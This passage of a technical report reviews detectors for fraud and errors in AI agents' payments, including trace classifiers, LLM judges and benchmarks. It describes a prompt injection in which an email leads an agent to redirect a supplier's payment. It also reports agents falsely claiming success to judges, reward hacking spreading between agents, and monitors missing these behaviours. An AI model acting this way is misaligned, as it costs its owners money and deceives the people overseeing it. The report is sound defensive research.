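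| Account takeover | Sessions | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.74 |

No single mechanism covered all 13 threats. Split deposits are a collective anomaly, so a detector has to add them up. The rules missed session hijacking because they didn't check whether one session appeared in two cities or on two devices. The combined system did worse than simple rules on account takeover, scoring 0.74 against their perfect 1.00. The rules probably scored perfectly because the simulated attacks contained exactly the signs they looked for.

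Payment redirection most closely matches the packaging supplier's case, because the amount is normal and only the recipient is new. The best F1 on transactions was 0.064, but session records raised it to 0.37. An operator should therefore give its detector the steps before a payment as well as the payment.

The combined system had an overall F1 of 0.79 on transactions, higher than its score for any single threat. Walusimbi and Ssentongo don't explain how they calculated the individual scores. If an alert about one threat counted as a false alarm for the other twelve, the rarer threats would score badly even when the system caught them. Attacks made up 5.25% of the transactions, about ten times the base rate in the running example, and precision would fall if attacks were rarer. The data were artificial, and both authors run a company that intends to sell the system.

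### Cold start and drift

A new agent has no history, a problem known as cold start. After ten payments, the estimated mean has a standard error of about $47, and the estimated standard deviation is typically off by about a quarter. After 200 payments, these errors fall to about $11 and 5%, so the accounts-payable agent has a usable baseline within a day. A supplier that bills monthly takes ten months to produce even ten invoices.

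Until then, the company can use data from similar suppliers or from the clerks who paid the same invoices before. It can also blend the two sources. Suppose a new supplier's first two invoices average $900, and the company gives the general mean of $400 the weight of five invoices. The starting baseline is (2 × 900 + 5 × 400) / 7, or about $543. The supplier's own invoices count for more as they accumulate. Clerks' payments are a better guide to amounts than to timing, because an agent works at a different speed.

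Drift is a change over time in what normal or bad behaviour looks like. Prices rise, the company adds suppliers, and fraudsters try new methods. A new version of an agent's underlying language model can also change the agent's behaviour overnight. Zhong and colleagues warn that fixed thresholds quickly become unreliable under such changes, and they consider automatic threshold adjustment under-researched. Rescaling the inputs doesn't fully solve the problem, because the relationship between the inputs and the score may have changed too.

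A baseline that adapts to legitimate changes can also adapt to fraudulent ones. A supplier that raises a weekly $400 invoice by 2% each time will charge about $800 after 35 weeks. If the detector uses an exponentially weighted mean with a weight of 0.2 on the newest invoice, no invoice is more than about 10% above the baseline. The company can catch this by also comparing each invoice with a fixed reference, such as the contract price or last year's average. It then has to update the reference after every genuine price rise, or the detector will keep raising false alarms.

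### Telling agents from people

A model trained on people's payments can flag an agent's legitimate payments as fraud. In Walusimbi and Ssentongo's system, the speed check reaches its maximum score at five transactions in ten minutes. The accounts-payable agent pays an invoice every 20 seconds, or 30 in ten minutes, so nearly all of its payments would get the maximum score. Ogunsusi's model uses night-time activity as a sign of fraud, but an agent may work at night because its owner scheduled it then.

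An agent may log in to a bank account from an unfamiliar device and go straight to the payment page, as a thief with a stolen password would. Help Net Security's *Oscilar Agentic Intelligence brings AI agent detection to real-time risk decisions* reports that legitimate agents can trigger many of the same signals as an account takeover. Control can also pass between the customer and the agent during a session, so a check at login isn't enough.

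Several vendors now sell software that tries to tell agents from people. Agents are easiest to recognise when they identify themselves, for example with a cryptographic signature that the bank can verify. Otherwise, the software looks for indirect signs. According to The Paypers, BioCatch examines unusual patterns of interaction, artificial keyboard or mouse input, browser permissions and the infrastructure the agent runs on. Feedzai combines behavioural analysis with cryptographic recognition of the customer's device, according to Biometric Update's *Feedzai adds AI agent detection to digital banking fraud prevention*.

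The available figures come from the vendors themselves:

- Oscilar identified 198,538 agent sessions on financial and business platforms between 1 September and 22 October 2026. Of these, 13% reached a payment page and 15% carried no declaration that an agent was in control. Control passed between a person and an agent in about one in nine of the interactive sessions it classified.
- BioCatch reports that close to half of the agent interactions it detected took place while someone was opening an account.
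- Feedzai reports that banks using its software found 44% more fraud in their highest-risk sessions, with no increase in false positives.

Oscilar's 15% covers only the agents its software found, so the true share of undeclared agents could be higher. Feedzai's 44% is hard to interpret without knowing how much fraud the banks found before.

Banks also disagree about how to treat agents they have recognised. In November 2026, several large US banks changed their terms to treat an agent's actions as authorised if the customer had given permission. Other banks in the US and UK have moved to block outside agents from customers' accounts altogether.

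The accounts-payable company can recognise its agent's payments more easily than its bank can, because the company's proxy already records which payments come from the agent. The company can keep separate baselines for the agent's and the clerks' payments. It can also ask the bank to register the agent, so that the bank doesn't freeze the account when the agent makes 30 payments in ten minutes.

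## Detectors that read an agent's tool calls

Walusimbi and Ssentongo's system found redirected payments more easily in session records than in transactions. For a financial agent, the closest equivalent to a session record is the proxy's log of tool calls. The table shows an invented example of this log for the packaging supplier.

| Task given to the agent | Tool call | Arguments | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
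| Sort this morning's supplier emails | open_email | Message 771 | "Our new account ends in 4471" |
| | update_supplier | Supplier 52, account 4471 | Saved |
| Pay the invoices due today (two days later) | get_invoice | Invoice 3308 | $850, supplier 52 |
| | get_supplier | Supplier 52 | Account 4471 |
| | create_payment | $850, account 4471 | Accepted |

A stream of payments would contain only the last row. The earlier rows show that the agent changed the bank details during a task that didn't call for it, asked nobody to approve the change, and took the account number from an email.

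Most detectors that use this log score one run at a time, where a run is the series of tool calls an agent makes for one task. The packaging case covers two runs, and the second looks routine on its own. Before scoring the payment, the company would have to attach the earlier steps that involved supplier 52, which it could get from Flink's keyed state, for example. It could also log the reasoning the agent writes between calls, but *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that visible reasoning is becoming a less dependable signal.

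### Templates learned from normal runs

Conformance checking requires someone to describe the permitted process. Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *TraceAegis*, derive the process from past normal runs instead. Their system, also called TraceAegis, needs only each tool's input, output and place in the order, all of which a proxy can record. It works as follows:

1. The program gives each tool a level, based on how early the tool appears in past runs. Tools that appear in either order share a level.
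2. It splits each run into chains that contain one tool from each level.
3. A language model turns each chain into a rule that states what the agent did and under what conditions. It then merges the rules for chains with the same tools.
4. When a new run arrives, the program checks that all its chains have appeared before. If they have, a language model checks that the conditions match as well.

Suppose the accounts-payable agent normally fetches an invoice, looks up the supplier, checks the purchase order and the delivery note in either order, and then pays. The two checks share a level, so TraceAegis splits the run into one chain through the purchase order and another through the delivery note. If the agent pays without either check, the resulting chain is new and TraceAegis flags it. But if the agent skips only the delivery note, the remaining chain matches a normal one and the run passes.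 The company would need a separate rule to catch that.

Liu and colleagues tested TraceAegis on a simulated procurement agent for a car manufacturer, which submits purchase requests but doesn't pay for anything. In 150 of the abnormal runs, the series of calls was new and malicious. In another 150, the series was familiar but the content was wrong, as when the agent sent a request for a supplier audit to the equipment division. The language model GPT-OSS-120B, working alone, found 134 of the new series but only 13 of the familiar ones. As part of TraceAegis, it found all 150 of the new series and 130 of the familiar ones. Splitting runs into chains seems to matter most. In a similar test with a medical agent, F1 fell from 0.95 to 0.50 without the chains, and to 0.89 without the conditions.

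The published precision and recall for the procurement test imply about 18 false alarms in 300 normal runs, a false-positive rate of 6%. At that rate, the accounts-payable agent would trigger 12 false alarms a day if it made one run per invoice. The simulated agents followed fixed workflows. An agent that chooses its own steps would produce more new chains, and so more false alarms.

### Autoencoders that compare a run with its task

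Other detectors start by converting each step into a text embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. In *Trajectory Guard*, Advani (2026) first averaged the embeddings of all the steps in a run and gave the average to an isolation forest. The forest's F1 was 0.53, lower than the score of about 0.63 from flagging every run in the same data. Advani attributes the low score to the averaging, because one wrong step in a run of ten contributes only a tenth of the average.

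Advani's own model, Trajectory Guard, is a recurrent autoencoder, so it takes the steps in order. One network reads the step embeddings one by one and compresses the run into 128 numbers, and another tries to rebuild the steps from them. A third converts the task description into 128 numbers of its own. Training minimises this quantity:

L = max(0, d(task, own run) − d(task, other run) + 1) + 0.5 × reconstruction error

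Here d is the distance between two sets of 128 numbers. The first term is zero only when a task is closer to its own run than to another task's run by at least 1. The second term is large when the network can't rebuild the steps. After training, a run that doesn't suit its task should be far from that task, and a run with a strange order of steps should be hard to rebuild. The model had an F1 of 0.82 when trained on the first term alone, 0.75 on the second alone, and 0.92 on both.

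These scores come from synthetic anomalies, which Advani made by having GPT-5 insert one to three wrong steps into good runs. Some are easy to spot, such as a search for new apps in the middle of changes to a phone contract. Trajectory Guard had a recall of 86% on attacked runs from RAS-Eval, a security benchmark for agents. That test contained no normal runs, so a detector that flagged everything would have scored 100%.

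F1 fell from 0.96 on runs of two to five steps to 0.87 on runs of 11 or more. The model has only 128 numbers to describe a run of any length, so it rebuilds long normal runs less accurately and flags more of them by mistake. A company whose agent pays 20 invoices in one run should therefore split the log by invoice before scoring it.

### Classifiers on the text of each call

In *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, Zavrak (2026) examined which parts of the log a detector needs. Some models received only metadata (the tool's name, a hash of the arguments and the length of the reply), while others received embeddings of the arguments and replies. The main test used sessions from RAS-Eval, of which 605 were benign and 3,797 had arguments, replies or both altered by an attacker.

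Zavrak measured performance mainly by AUROC, the area under the ROC curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen attacked session scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one, with ties counting as half. If two attacked sessions score 0.9 and 0.6 and two benign ones score 0.7 and 0.2, the attacked session scores higher in three of the four attacked-benign pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random scores give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

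| Information | Model | AUROC, new tasks | AUROC, random split |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Metadata | Neural network | 0.640 | 0.898 |
| Content | Neural network | 0.891 | 0.992 |
| Content | XGBoost | 0.975 | Not reported |

Metadata reveals little because the attacks mostly leave the choice of tools unchanged. If an attacker replaces the account number in a payment request, the agent still calls the same tool and gets a reply of about the same length. Among models given the content, the simpler ones did best, with XGBoost outperforming every neural network, including those that represented each session as a graph of connected calls.

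The last column of the table shows how much the choice of test data can inflate a result. RAS-Eval contains 80 tasks, each of which appears in many sessions, so a random split puts sessions from the same task in both the training and the test data. Different tasks use different tools, so a model can learn to recognise tasks whose sessions were often attacked without learning anything about attacks. When Zavrak kept the test tasks out of the training data, the metadata result fell from 0.90 to 0.64. A company that tests a detector on its own payments should likewise keep some suppliers or types of task entirely out of the training data and use them for testing.

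Even the stricter results may be too high. The attacked sessions all came from one language model and the benign ones from eight, so a detector could learn to recognise that model's writing style instead of the attacks. On a second benchmark, with shorter sessions and subtler attacks, the best AUROC was 0.78.

One of the neural networks caught 87% of attacks that changed both arguments and replies, but only 37% of those that changed the arguments alone. This is worrying for payments, because redirecting one may require changing only the account number, and replacing a single value barely changes the embedding. Comparing the account number with the one on file would catch the change without any model, provided nobody had altered the file first.

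Precision on RAS-Eval also doesn't reliably indicate precision in use, because 86% of sessions in the full dataset are attacked. At its standard threshold, XGBoost caught 92.7% of attacked sessions and flagged 7.1% of benign ones, which would give a precision of about 99% on the full dataset. At the running example's base rate of 0.5%, 10,000 sessions would include 50 bad ones. The detector would catch about 46 of them and raise 706 false alarms, for a precision of 6%. The AUROC would be the same in both cases, because it doesn't depend on the share of attacked sessions. At the same 0.5% base rate, precision would be about 7% for TraceAegis and 9% for Trajectory Guard.

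A higher threshold would reduce the false alarms, but the test data can't show by how much. Each test used only about 120 benign sessions, so a single false alarm changes the measured rate by almost a percentage point. An operator who wants a rate of 0.1% would have to measure it on thousands of benign sessions.

Zavrak's detector also works only after a session has ended, because it combines all the calls before it produces a score. By then the bank may have sent the money. Zavrak recommends the detector for audits and investigations, and leaves scoring during a session to future work.

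### Where a 66.7% false-positive rate came from

Zavrak describes two earlier detectors incorrectly. The paper's comparison table lists Trajectory Guard as rule-based, but it is a neural network trained on 5,752 normal runs. The table also lists XGBoost and random forests as the models in a study of OpenTelemetry traces, and the text reports a 66.7% false-positive rate for that study. Readers could conclude that ordinary classifiers fail on this kind of data.

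*Temporal Attack Pattern Detection in Multi-Agent AI Workflows* (Del Rosario, 2025) tested a language model with eight billion parameters, fine-tuned on security data, on 30 traces, half of them benign. The model labelled 10 of the 15 benign traces malicious, a false positive rate of 67%. With so few traces, the true rate could plausibly be from about 42% to 85%. The model labelled the other five benign traces and the remaining six attacks "suspicious". If that label counts as an alert, the model raised an alert on every trace.

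Del Rosario attributes the false alarms to the training data, an estimated 90% of which concerned attacks. The model apparently learned to treat any series of steps as a threat. When an agent queried a database, made a PDF and emailed the report, the model classified this as data theft. Telling the model that most business workflows are harmless, and giving it examples, left the results unchanged. The model had nevertheless answered 74% of multiple-choice security questions correctly, so a detector's score on such questions is a poor guide to its false-positive rate.

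### Language models as judges

A general language model can also judge an agent's run without extra training. The operator gives it the task and a record of the run, and asks whether anything went wrong. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that language models are now commonly used to review an agent's actions, its written reasoning or both.

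On Advani's synthetic anomalies, three older models, called through an API as judges, had F1 scores between 0.85 and 0.95, and the best slightly outperformed Trajectory Guard. The judges took 557 to 735 milliseconds per run, while Trajectory Guard took 32 on a GPU and 161 on a CPU. Newer models may be more accurate.

The delay hardly matters for an agent that spends 20 seconds on each invoice. A judge that reviewed the run after each of nine steps would add five to seven seconds per invoice, which a supplier wouldn't notice. The same delay could cost a trading agent money, because the price may move during the review.

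Companies can also train a smaller model as the judge. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TrajAD*, fine-tuned a model with four billion parameters to detect abnormal runs and locate the first wrong step in each. To create the training data, they took good runs, inserted an error at a chosen step and had a strong language model continue from there, so they knew where each error began without anyone having to label it. The errors were wrong actions, wasted steps, or carrying on after the agent should have stopped.

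The trained model had an F1 of 82%, compared with 70% before training. It also found the step containing the error in 54% of cases, while every untrained judge did so in fewer than 10%. When Liu and colleagues left one type of task out of the training data, the model detected errors in that type almost as well as before, but it found the step in only 38% of cases instead of 53%. A clerk could use the model's answer to choose which step to check first, but would have to expect it to be wrong about half the time. Liu and colleagues also suggest returning the agent to the point before the error and letting it try again. That works for a draft payment, but not for one that the bank has sent and can't recall.

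Scores for locating the step where an agent went wrong can be misleading. Naagarajan and Streif (2026) found in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* that always guessing the last step was correct 67% to 96% of the time, because of how people had labelled the data. To avoid a similar problem, the earlier TrajAD evaluation gave credit only if the model also described the error.

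Judges do much worse when an agent leaves a task unfinished. Naagarajan and Streif studied such silent failures in simulated airline and retail customer service. Their judge called 99% of runs failures. About 90% had in fact failed, so most of its verdicts were right, but they were useless for telling good runs from bad. Even ranking runs by the judge's confidence gave an AUROC of only 0.43, compared with 0.64 for transcript length alone.

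*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) reports a similar weakness for five judges, each tested with five kinds of prompt. On a customer-service benchmark, none exceeded an AUROC of 0.65, even when given the full task specification. On another benchmark, GPT-4o reached at most 0.54, while a trained detector reached 0.95 on tasks absent from its training data. The judges tended to rate agents that admitted failure lower than agents that falsely claimed success.

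The accounts-payable agent might report that it has paid all 200 invoices when it has paid only 197. A judge model may well accept the report, so the company should compare the list of invoices with the bank's records. That comparison doesn't require a model and would reveal the three missing payments.

A detector that measured the agent model's internal activity did better in Naagarajan and Streif's tests, with an AUROC of 0.79. This method requires access to the model's internals, which a company normally lacks when it rents a model over an API. Because precision stays low when failures are rare, the researchers recommend using such scores to decide which runs a person should review first.

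### Few of the tests involve finance

Most of these benchmarks have little to do with finance. RAS-Eval's tasks involve calendars, alarms, files, databases and web searches. TrajAD's training data covers mathematics, reasoning, programming, web browsing and simulated physical tasks. Trajectory Guard's data includes some banking tasks, along with tasks from telecoms and other fields.

One of the few financial datasets comes from a stock-market assistant. In *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories*, Pathak, Kumar and colleagues (2025) recorded the assistant's runs with OpenTelemetry and summarised each run in 16 features, such as number of steps, tools used and time taken. XGBoost classified 98% of runs correctly and an isolation forest 89%. The isolation forest did far better than in Advani's test, probably because it received counts and times instead of averaged text.

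The assistant looks up prices and recommendations but doesn't trade, so no run could lose money directly. The labels made anomalies easier to detect. Pathak and colleagues called a run anomalous if it contained an error, left the expected path or used any agent or tool more than once. The features include the total number of steps and the number of different steps, and comparing the two reveals most repeats. XGBoost may therefore have partly relearned the labelling rule. The anomalies it missed were mostly short runs that left the expected path without repeating a step or causing an error. Under the same rule, an accounts-payable agent that correctly paid two invoices in one run would count as anomalous.

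## Which losses the detectors catch and which they miss

Agentic Commerce Bench, whose simulated traffic includes the double payments described earlier, tests detectors on losses that most other benchmarks leave out. Srivastava and Paul designed it around the fact that an agent can lose money even when no one attacks it. For example, a seller can deliver a real service and pass every identity check, because its web address and payment account are correct, but still charge 30% more than its listed price.

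### Five levels of evidence

The benchmark divides the evidence about a payment into five levels. At each level, some evidence comes from the current request alone and some from history.

| Level | Evidence from one request | Evidence from history |
|---|---|---|
| Agent reasoning | Stated purpose, sources of instructions | Changes in reasoning or configuration |
| Request | Amount, payee, idempotency key | Payment speed, the agent's usual spending |
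| Settlement rail | Whether the payment settled | How often settlements fail |
| Counterparty | Whether the price and payee are as expected | Price changes, reliability, age |
| Principal | Whether the owner authorised this action | Total spending by all the owner's agents |

A check on a single request needs no memory and can safely refuse the payment if information is missing. A check that uses history can't refuse every payment that lacks it, because every new customer's agent starts without a history and would never get a payment through.

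A detector can find a loss only if evidence of it exists at the level the detector monitors, a principle Srivastava and Paul call jurisdiction. If someone replaces a seller's payment address after the agent has decided to buy, the agent's reasoning contains no trace of the change. The benchmark therefore marks detectors that read only reasoning "not applicable" for this loss instead of scoring them zero. An instruction hidden in an email, by contrast, enters the agent's reasoning first and affects the payment request only if the agent obeys it.

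No single party has evidence from all five levels. For the packaging payment, the accounts-payable company has the agent's reasoning, the request and the mandate. The bank knows whether the money arrived, and the supplier knows what it charges other customers.

### Twenty kinds of loss

The benchmark has twenty classes of loss in four families. Losses in the first family break a fixed rule, such as a spending limit. In the second, each payment is within the rules but the series is not. The third covers genuine sellers who take too much, and the fourth covers faults in the agent, such as obeying an injected instruction. Each test case is a synthetic session made up of a series of actions by one agent. Srivastava and Paul based the sessions on prices from 1,647 services and records of 1,068 settlements on a real payment system.

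The losses were designed not to be too easy to detect. Each agent's limit is between 2.5 and 12 times its typical spending, so a five-cent payment can be excessive for one agent and ordinary for another. Prices also vary among legitimate purchases, of which 14.6% cost over 15% more than the seller had quoted and 4.8% cost over 45% more.

The researchers tested their own detectors, which include checks on prices, payees, spending patterns and duplicate charges, along with a judge that reads the agent's reasoning. They set the thresholds using only clean traffic, with a review budget (the share of legitimate traffic that an operator accepts having flagged) of 10%. They applied the budget to the detectors' combined score because seven detectors that each flagged 10% of legitimate traffic would together flag 47%.

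On separate test traffic, the detectors flagged 6.5% of 1,821 clean sessions. Repeating the whole procedure twice with new agents and traffic gave 7.6% and 7.2%. At 6.5%, the accounts-payable agent would trigger 13 false alarms a day if each invoice were one session. The 6.5% rate is also the baseline for chance, since flagging sessions at random at that rate would flag about 6.5% of every class.

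| Result | Classes and share flagged |
|---|---|
| Found reliably | Identity mismatch (100%), retry farming (100%), replayed idempotency key (96%), payment over the limit (90%), steadily rising payments (89%) |
| Found in part | Planned evasion (72%), action that contradicts the stated intent (59%), payments split to stay under a limit (53%), fees added step by step (43%), obeying an injected instruction (38%), poisoned tool description (35%), rapid payments (11%) |
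| No better than chance | Substituted payee (6%), price discrimination (6%), service laundering (6%), silent downgrade (4%), overcharging (3%), purchase outside the agent's field (3%), phantom fee (0%), rotating payees (0%) |

The detection of rapid payments is a doubtful success, because 11% is only 4 of 37 cases. The perfect score for identity mismatches is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the detector compares the identity an agent claims with the one it has proved, and the two always match in clean traffic. The results for spending limits, replayed keys and rising payments are more informative about detection, because they depend on thresholds fitted to each agent's spending.

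The detectors caught 3% of purchases outside the agent's field, whereas fixed permission checks caught every such payment in Ogunsusi's simulation. This benchmark doesn't score checks at the principal's level, and the detectors had little other evidence to use because median prices were similar in all eight service categories. A substituted payee, the class closest to the packaging case, may also be hard to detect because the best evidence is the seller's usual account. That evidence belongs to the counterparty level, which the tested detectors use little.

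### Why overcharging looks normal

The overcharging sellers in the benchmark charge 15% to 70% more than they quoted. Honest sellers' prices rise by similar amounts, so the price check has to tolerate increases of up to 45% to stay within the review budget. Cutting the tolerance to 15% would catch every overcharge but would also flag 14.6% of honest purchases. For the accounts-payable agent, that would mean about 29 false alarms a day from the price check alone.

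The tolerance doesn't fully explain why the detectors found only 3%. If the overcharges were spread evenly between 15% and 70%, nearly half would exceed 45%. A high price on its own probably adds too little to the combined score to trigger an alert.

### Duplicate payments and jailbreaks

In retry farming, a seller gets an agent to pay again for the same purchase. The duplicate-payment check found all 28 cases. It also flagged 410 of the 411 sessions in which an agent paid twice with no attacker involved. The check looks for two payments that share a request identifier, so it cannot distinguish a dishonest seller from a network fault.

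A gate can hold the second payment whatever the reason for the duplicate, but whoever investigates needs to find the cause. If the agent's retry code is faulty, duplicates should appear with many sellers. If most duplicates involve one seller, the company should look at how that seller reports failed payments.

Srivastava and Paul also tested garak, NVIDIA's open-source security scanner, on the four classes that involve the agent itself. They ran its jailbreak detectors, which look for prompts meant to make a model ignore its rules, on the agents' written reasoning. Garak scored zero on all four classes. To check that it was working, they gave it a known jailbreak and a plan to split a payment to stay under a limit. It detected the jailbreak but missed the plan, which is an ordinary sentence about payments with none of the language a jailbreak scanner looks for.

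A language model used as a judge had the opposite results on the same two texts. Across the four classes, it found 26% of cases with a false-positive rate of 13.3%, while the paper's own pattern-based judge found 20% with no false positives. Neither comparison covers much variety, because the 758 reasoning samples contain only 51 different texts.

### How far to trust the benchmark

Each class has only about 30 cases, so a class's true detection rate could differ from the measured one by up to 19 percentage points, and small differences between classes could easily be due to chance. The detectors flagged 1 of 36 overcharges, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 15%, still a poor result. These results apply only to a 10% review budget, and the detectors would catch more with a larger one.

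The traffic comes from one company's payment system, where the median payment was $0.007 and checking a payment by hand would cost far more than the payment itself. Prices for services bought with such small payments may vary more than prices on $400 invoices from regular suppliers. The attacks are also fixed in advance, whereas a real adversary who learned how a detector worked could change tactics to avoid it.

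The researchers work for Gordon AI, which runs the payment system and develops the detectors. They have a reason to show that general security tools fail, but less reason to report that their own detectors do no better than chance on eight classes. To check that the benchmark could rank detectors correctly, they weakened their detectors in four steps. The scores fell in the right order, so the poor results are unlikely to come from a benchmark that can't measure detection.

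Detectors did much better on an earlier version of the benchmark. Gordon's *acb-guard-session-graph-rf*, which describes a detector the company released, reports an F1 of 0.93 and no false positives for the full set of detectors on 15 attack scenarios. In one scenario, an agent looks up 15 services before making a single payment. Normal agents look up about one, so this agent is 46 standard deviations from the average. The newer version has no such gaps because it requires every class of loss to overlap with normal traffic on the feature that the attack changes.

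### Harm within the normal range

No threshold can separate an improper payment from an honest one when both have the same measurements, as can happen with overcharging or a forged $400 invoice.

*Project Hertha*, a joint study by the BIS Innovation Hub and the Bank of England, found a similar problem in money laundering. It simulated a year of payments from 1.8 million personal bank accounts, with 1% of the accounts in its training data involved in crime. Each method could flag 1% of accounts. Anomaly detectors that had no examples of past crimes found 6% of the illicit accounts, compared with 39% for models trained on known cases and about 1% for random choice. Unusual behaviour was therefore some evidence of crime, but 92% to 95% of the anomaly detectors' alerts were for innocent accounts.

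Better evidence, such as the quoted price on a purchase order, helps more than a new threshold.

### Authorised but unwanted payments

Detectors can miss a payment that the mandate permits but the owner doesn't want. Suppose the finance department decides to cancel a $400 software subscription and nobody tells the agent. The renewal invoice comes from an approved supplier, for the usual amount and within the mandate, so the agent pays it. The decision to cancel exists only in a manager's email, so no detector can compare the payment with it.

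Signed mandates don't close this gap. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (de Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues, 2026) points out that payment protocols sign the transaction but not the decision that led to it. The signature shows which goods the agent agreed to buy, but the owner may have asked for different ones.

A detector can catch some errors by comparing the agent's reasoning with its action. In Agentic Commerce Bench, the language model judge caught only 5% of the actions that contradicted the agent's stated intent, because it was given the reasoning but not the payment. The full set of detectors, which had both, caught 59%. This comparison misses errors in which the agent misunderstands what the owner wants and acts on that misunderstanding, because its reasoning and payment then agree.

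The company can reduce the problem by making mandates more specific, for example by approving individual purchase orders instead of all supplier invoices up to $2,000. This takes more staff time and leaves the agent fewer decisions to make.

### Gradual shifts that move the baseline

*Agentic Commerce Bench*'s detectors found 89% of steadily rising payments, but those increases took place within a single session. Detectors that use a moving baseline can miss slower changes, such as a supplier's invoice rising by 2% each week, because the baseline shifts with them. *From Noise to Signal* (2026) describes the same weakness in security log monitoring.

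A moving baseline can also absorb a sudden change within a day. Take the tax error that adds about $40 to every invoice, and a baseline that gives each new payment a weight of 0.01. After n payments, the baseline has absorbed this share of the change:

1 − 0.99ⁿ

The share reaches half after 69 payments and 87% after 200, which is one day's work, so by then the baseline has risen from $400 to about $435. The agent is still overpaying by $40 each time, but its payments now average only about $5 above the baseline.

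CUSUM has the same weakness if it measures deviations from a moving baseline. With a fixed mean of $400, the version tuned to this error would raise an alarm after about 75 payments on average. With the moving baseline, the error would add only about 4 to the sum before its effect faded. The alarm limit is 12.5, so the detector could easily miss the error. The company should run CUSUM against a fixed mean. It can also record the moving baseline and alert a clerk when the baseline rises by $30 in a day.

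### Agents that change together

A company with ten agents might compare each with the other nine. If one agent starts to overpay, it stands out, even when prices in general are changing. But if a software update makes all ten pay an average of $440 when they should pay $400, the comparison shows no difference.

Agents built on the same language model are especially likely to change together. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that a single unusual input can make all of them fail at once. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, measured how strongly such errors coincide. When ten copies of a small open model answered questions with two possible answers, the correlation ρ between their errors was about 0.70. The researchers converted this into an effective number of independent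 agents:

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.70) ≈ 1.4

Ten agents therefore provided little more information than one, and increasing to 40 made almost no difference. Mixing two families of models raised the effective number of agents from 1.4 to about 2.3. Using several vendors is only a partial remedy. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) reports that models from different developers also give the same wrong answers more often than chance would predict. These studies tested answers to questions, so the correlations for payment errors could be higher or lower.

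Agents may also copy one another's cheating. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied networks of 256 agents working on programming problems and found that 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. In smaller teams, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, although one of the models tested, Claude Opus 5.5, never did.

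The company can make peer comparison more useful by updating two of its ten agents a few days before the others. An error in the update then appears as a difference between the two groups. The company should also keep comparing all ten agents with records they can't change, such as purchase orders.

### Facts held by another firm

Some losses would be easy to find if one firm had another's records. Suppose fraudsters persuade six companies to redirect one payment each to the same account. Each company records only one payment to a new account, which often happens for legitimate reasons, but the bank that holds the account has records of all six.

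Price discrimination is hard to detect for the same reason. A buyer that always pays 20% more than other customers has a stable price history with the seller. Only the seller, or someone who collects prices from many buyers, can compare what different buyers pay.

*Project Hertha* used a simulation to test how much sharing information would help banks find illicit accounts. Banks working alone found 44% of them, and banks that could also use risk scores based on payments between all the banks found 49%. For laundering patterns that weren't in the models' training data, the share rose more, from 33% to 41%. The simulation didn't include business accounts, so it can't show how well sharing would work for redirected supplier payments.

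### What signed quotes and price histories could add

The detectors did no better than chance on four of the six classes involving genuine sellers. Srivastava and Paul argue that some of these losses are undetectable only because their agents pay in a single step, with no separate checkout. They expect two of the undetectable classes, including overcharging, to become checkable in systems where the seller commits to a total before taking the money.

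Under the *Checkout Capability* of the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), the seller returns an itemised total, and the agent's platform must not complete the purchase on its own if the items don't add up. If the two sides use signed mandates, UCP's *AP2 Mandates Extension* also requires the seller to confirm at completion that the price and items still match the signed terms. The company shouldn't rely on a dishonest seller to make that check, but it can make the same comparison itself. An overcharge then appears as a difference between two recorded amounts, so the company doesn't need to estimate how much honest prices vary.

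Results from another benchmark suggest that such comparisons would catch many errors. Chen, Hsieh and Fu (2026), in *Agent Money Benchmark*, had 12 models buy data from simulated sellers, some of them dishonest. The agents paid in 60 of the 343 cases where a seller asked for more than the listed price, and in 52 of the 108 cases where a seller charged again for something the agent had already bought. The three best models made no payment or budget errors in 80 tasks. Ordinary code in a proxy could make the same checks for a weaker model, using only the price list and the agent's receipts. The budgets were small, and each model tried each task once. The researchers' company runs the service through which the agents accessed the models.

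The main obstacle is that sellers often don't publish a complete price. de Valois-Franklin and colleagues ran an automated assessment of 330 merchants with online stores and could determine the full cost, including taxes and fees, at only 18. The number is low partly because only 115 merchants provided enough evidence for an overall ranking. Even so, an agent often has no firm total to compare with the final charge until checkout.

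A signed quote also doesn't show whether the quoted price is fair. To check this, Srivastava and Paul propose using price histories collected outside the transaction. A seller can slowly change what one buyer regards as normal, but to change an outside record, it would have to raise its advertised price for everyone. Comparing the agent's quote with the prices offered to other buyers could also reveal price discrimination.

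Collecting such prices is feasible for services that use x402, the protocol for payments between machines, because their servers send a price before the buyer pays. Animica's *x402 Price Index* reports contacting 26,366 service addresses in under three weeks and obtaining a readable price from 13,648 of them. But the number of observations equals the number of addresses, so the index had only one reading for each and no price history for any seller yet. Animica sells the full data, and a buyer would need to check its accuracy.

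Srivastava and Paul have no agent traffic from a checkout system and don't estimate how many more losses these measures would catch. The accounts-payable company is better placed than their agents because its purchase orders already contain agreed prices. But neither a signed quote nor a price history would reveal a silent downgrade, in which the seller charges the agreed price but delivers a cheaper service.

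## Placing the check before, during or after a payment

A detector can stop the $850 packaging payment only if it produces a score before the money leaves. An inline check holds the payment until the score is ready. A parallel check lets the payment go ahead during the analysis and triggers a recall or a freeze if the result is bad. The company can also check payments after they settle.

| Placement | What it can prevent | Delay to a legitimate payment |
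|---|---|---|
| Inline | The payment it scores | The full time of the check |
| Alongside | Later payments, and this one if someone can still cancel it | None |
| Afterwards | Repeats of the same error or fraud | None |

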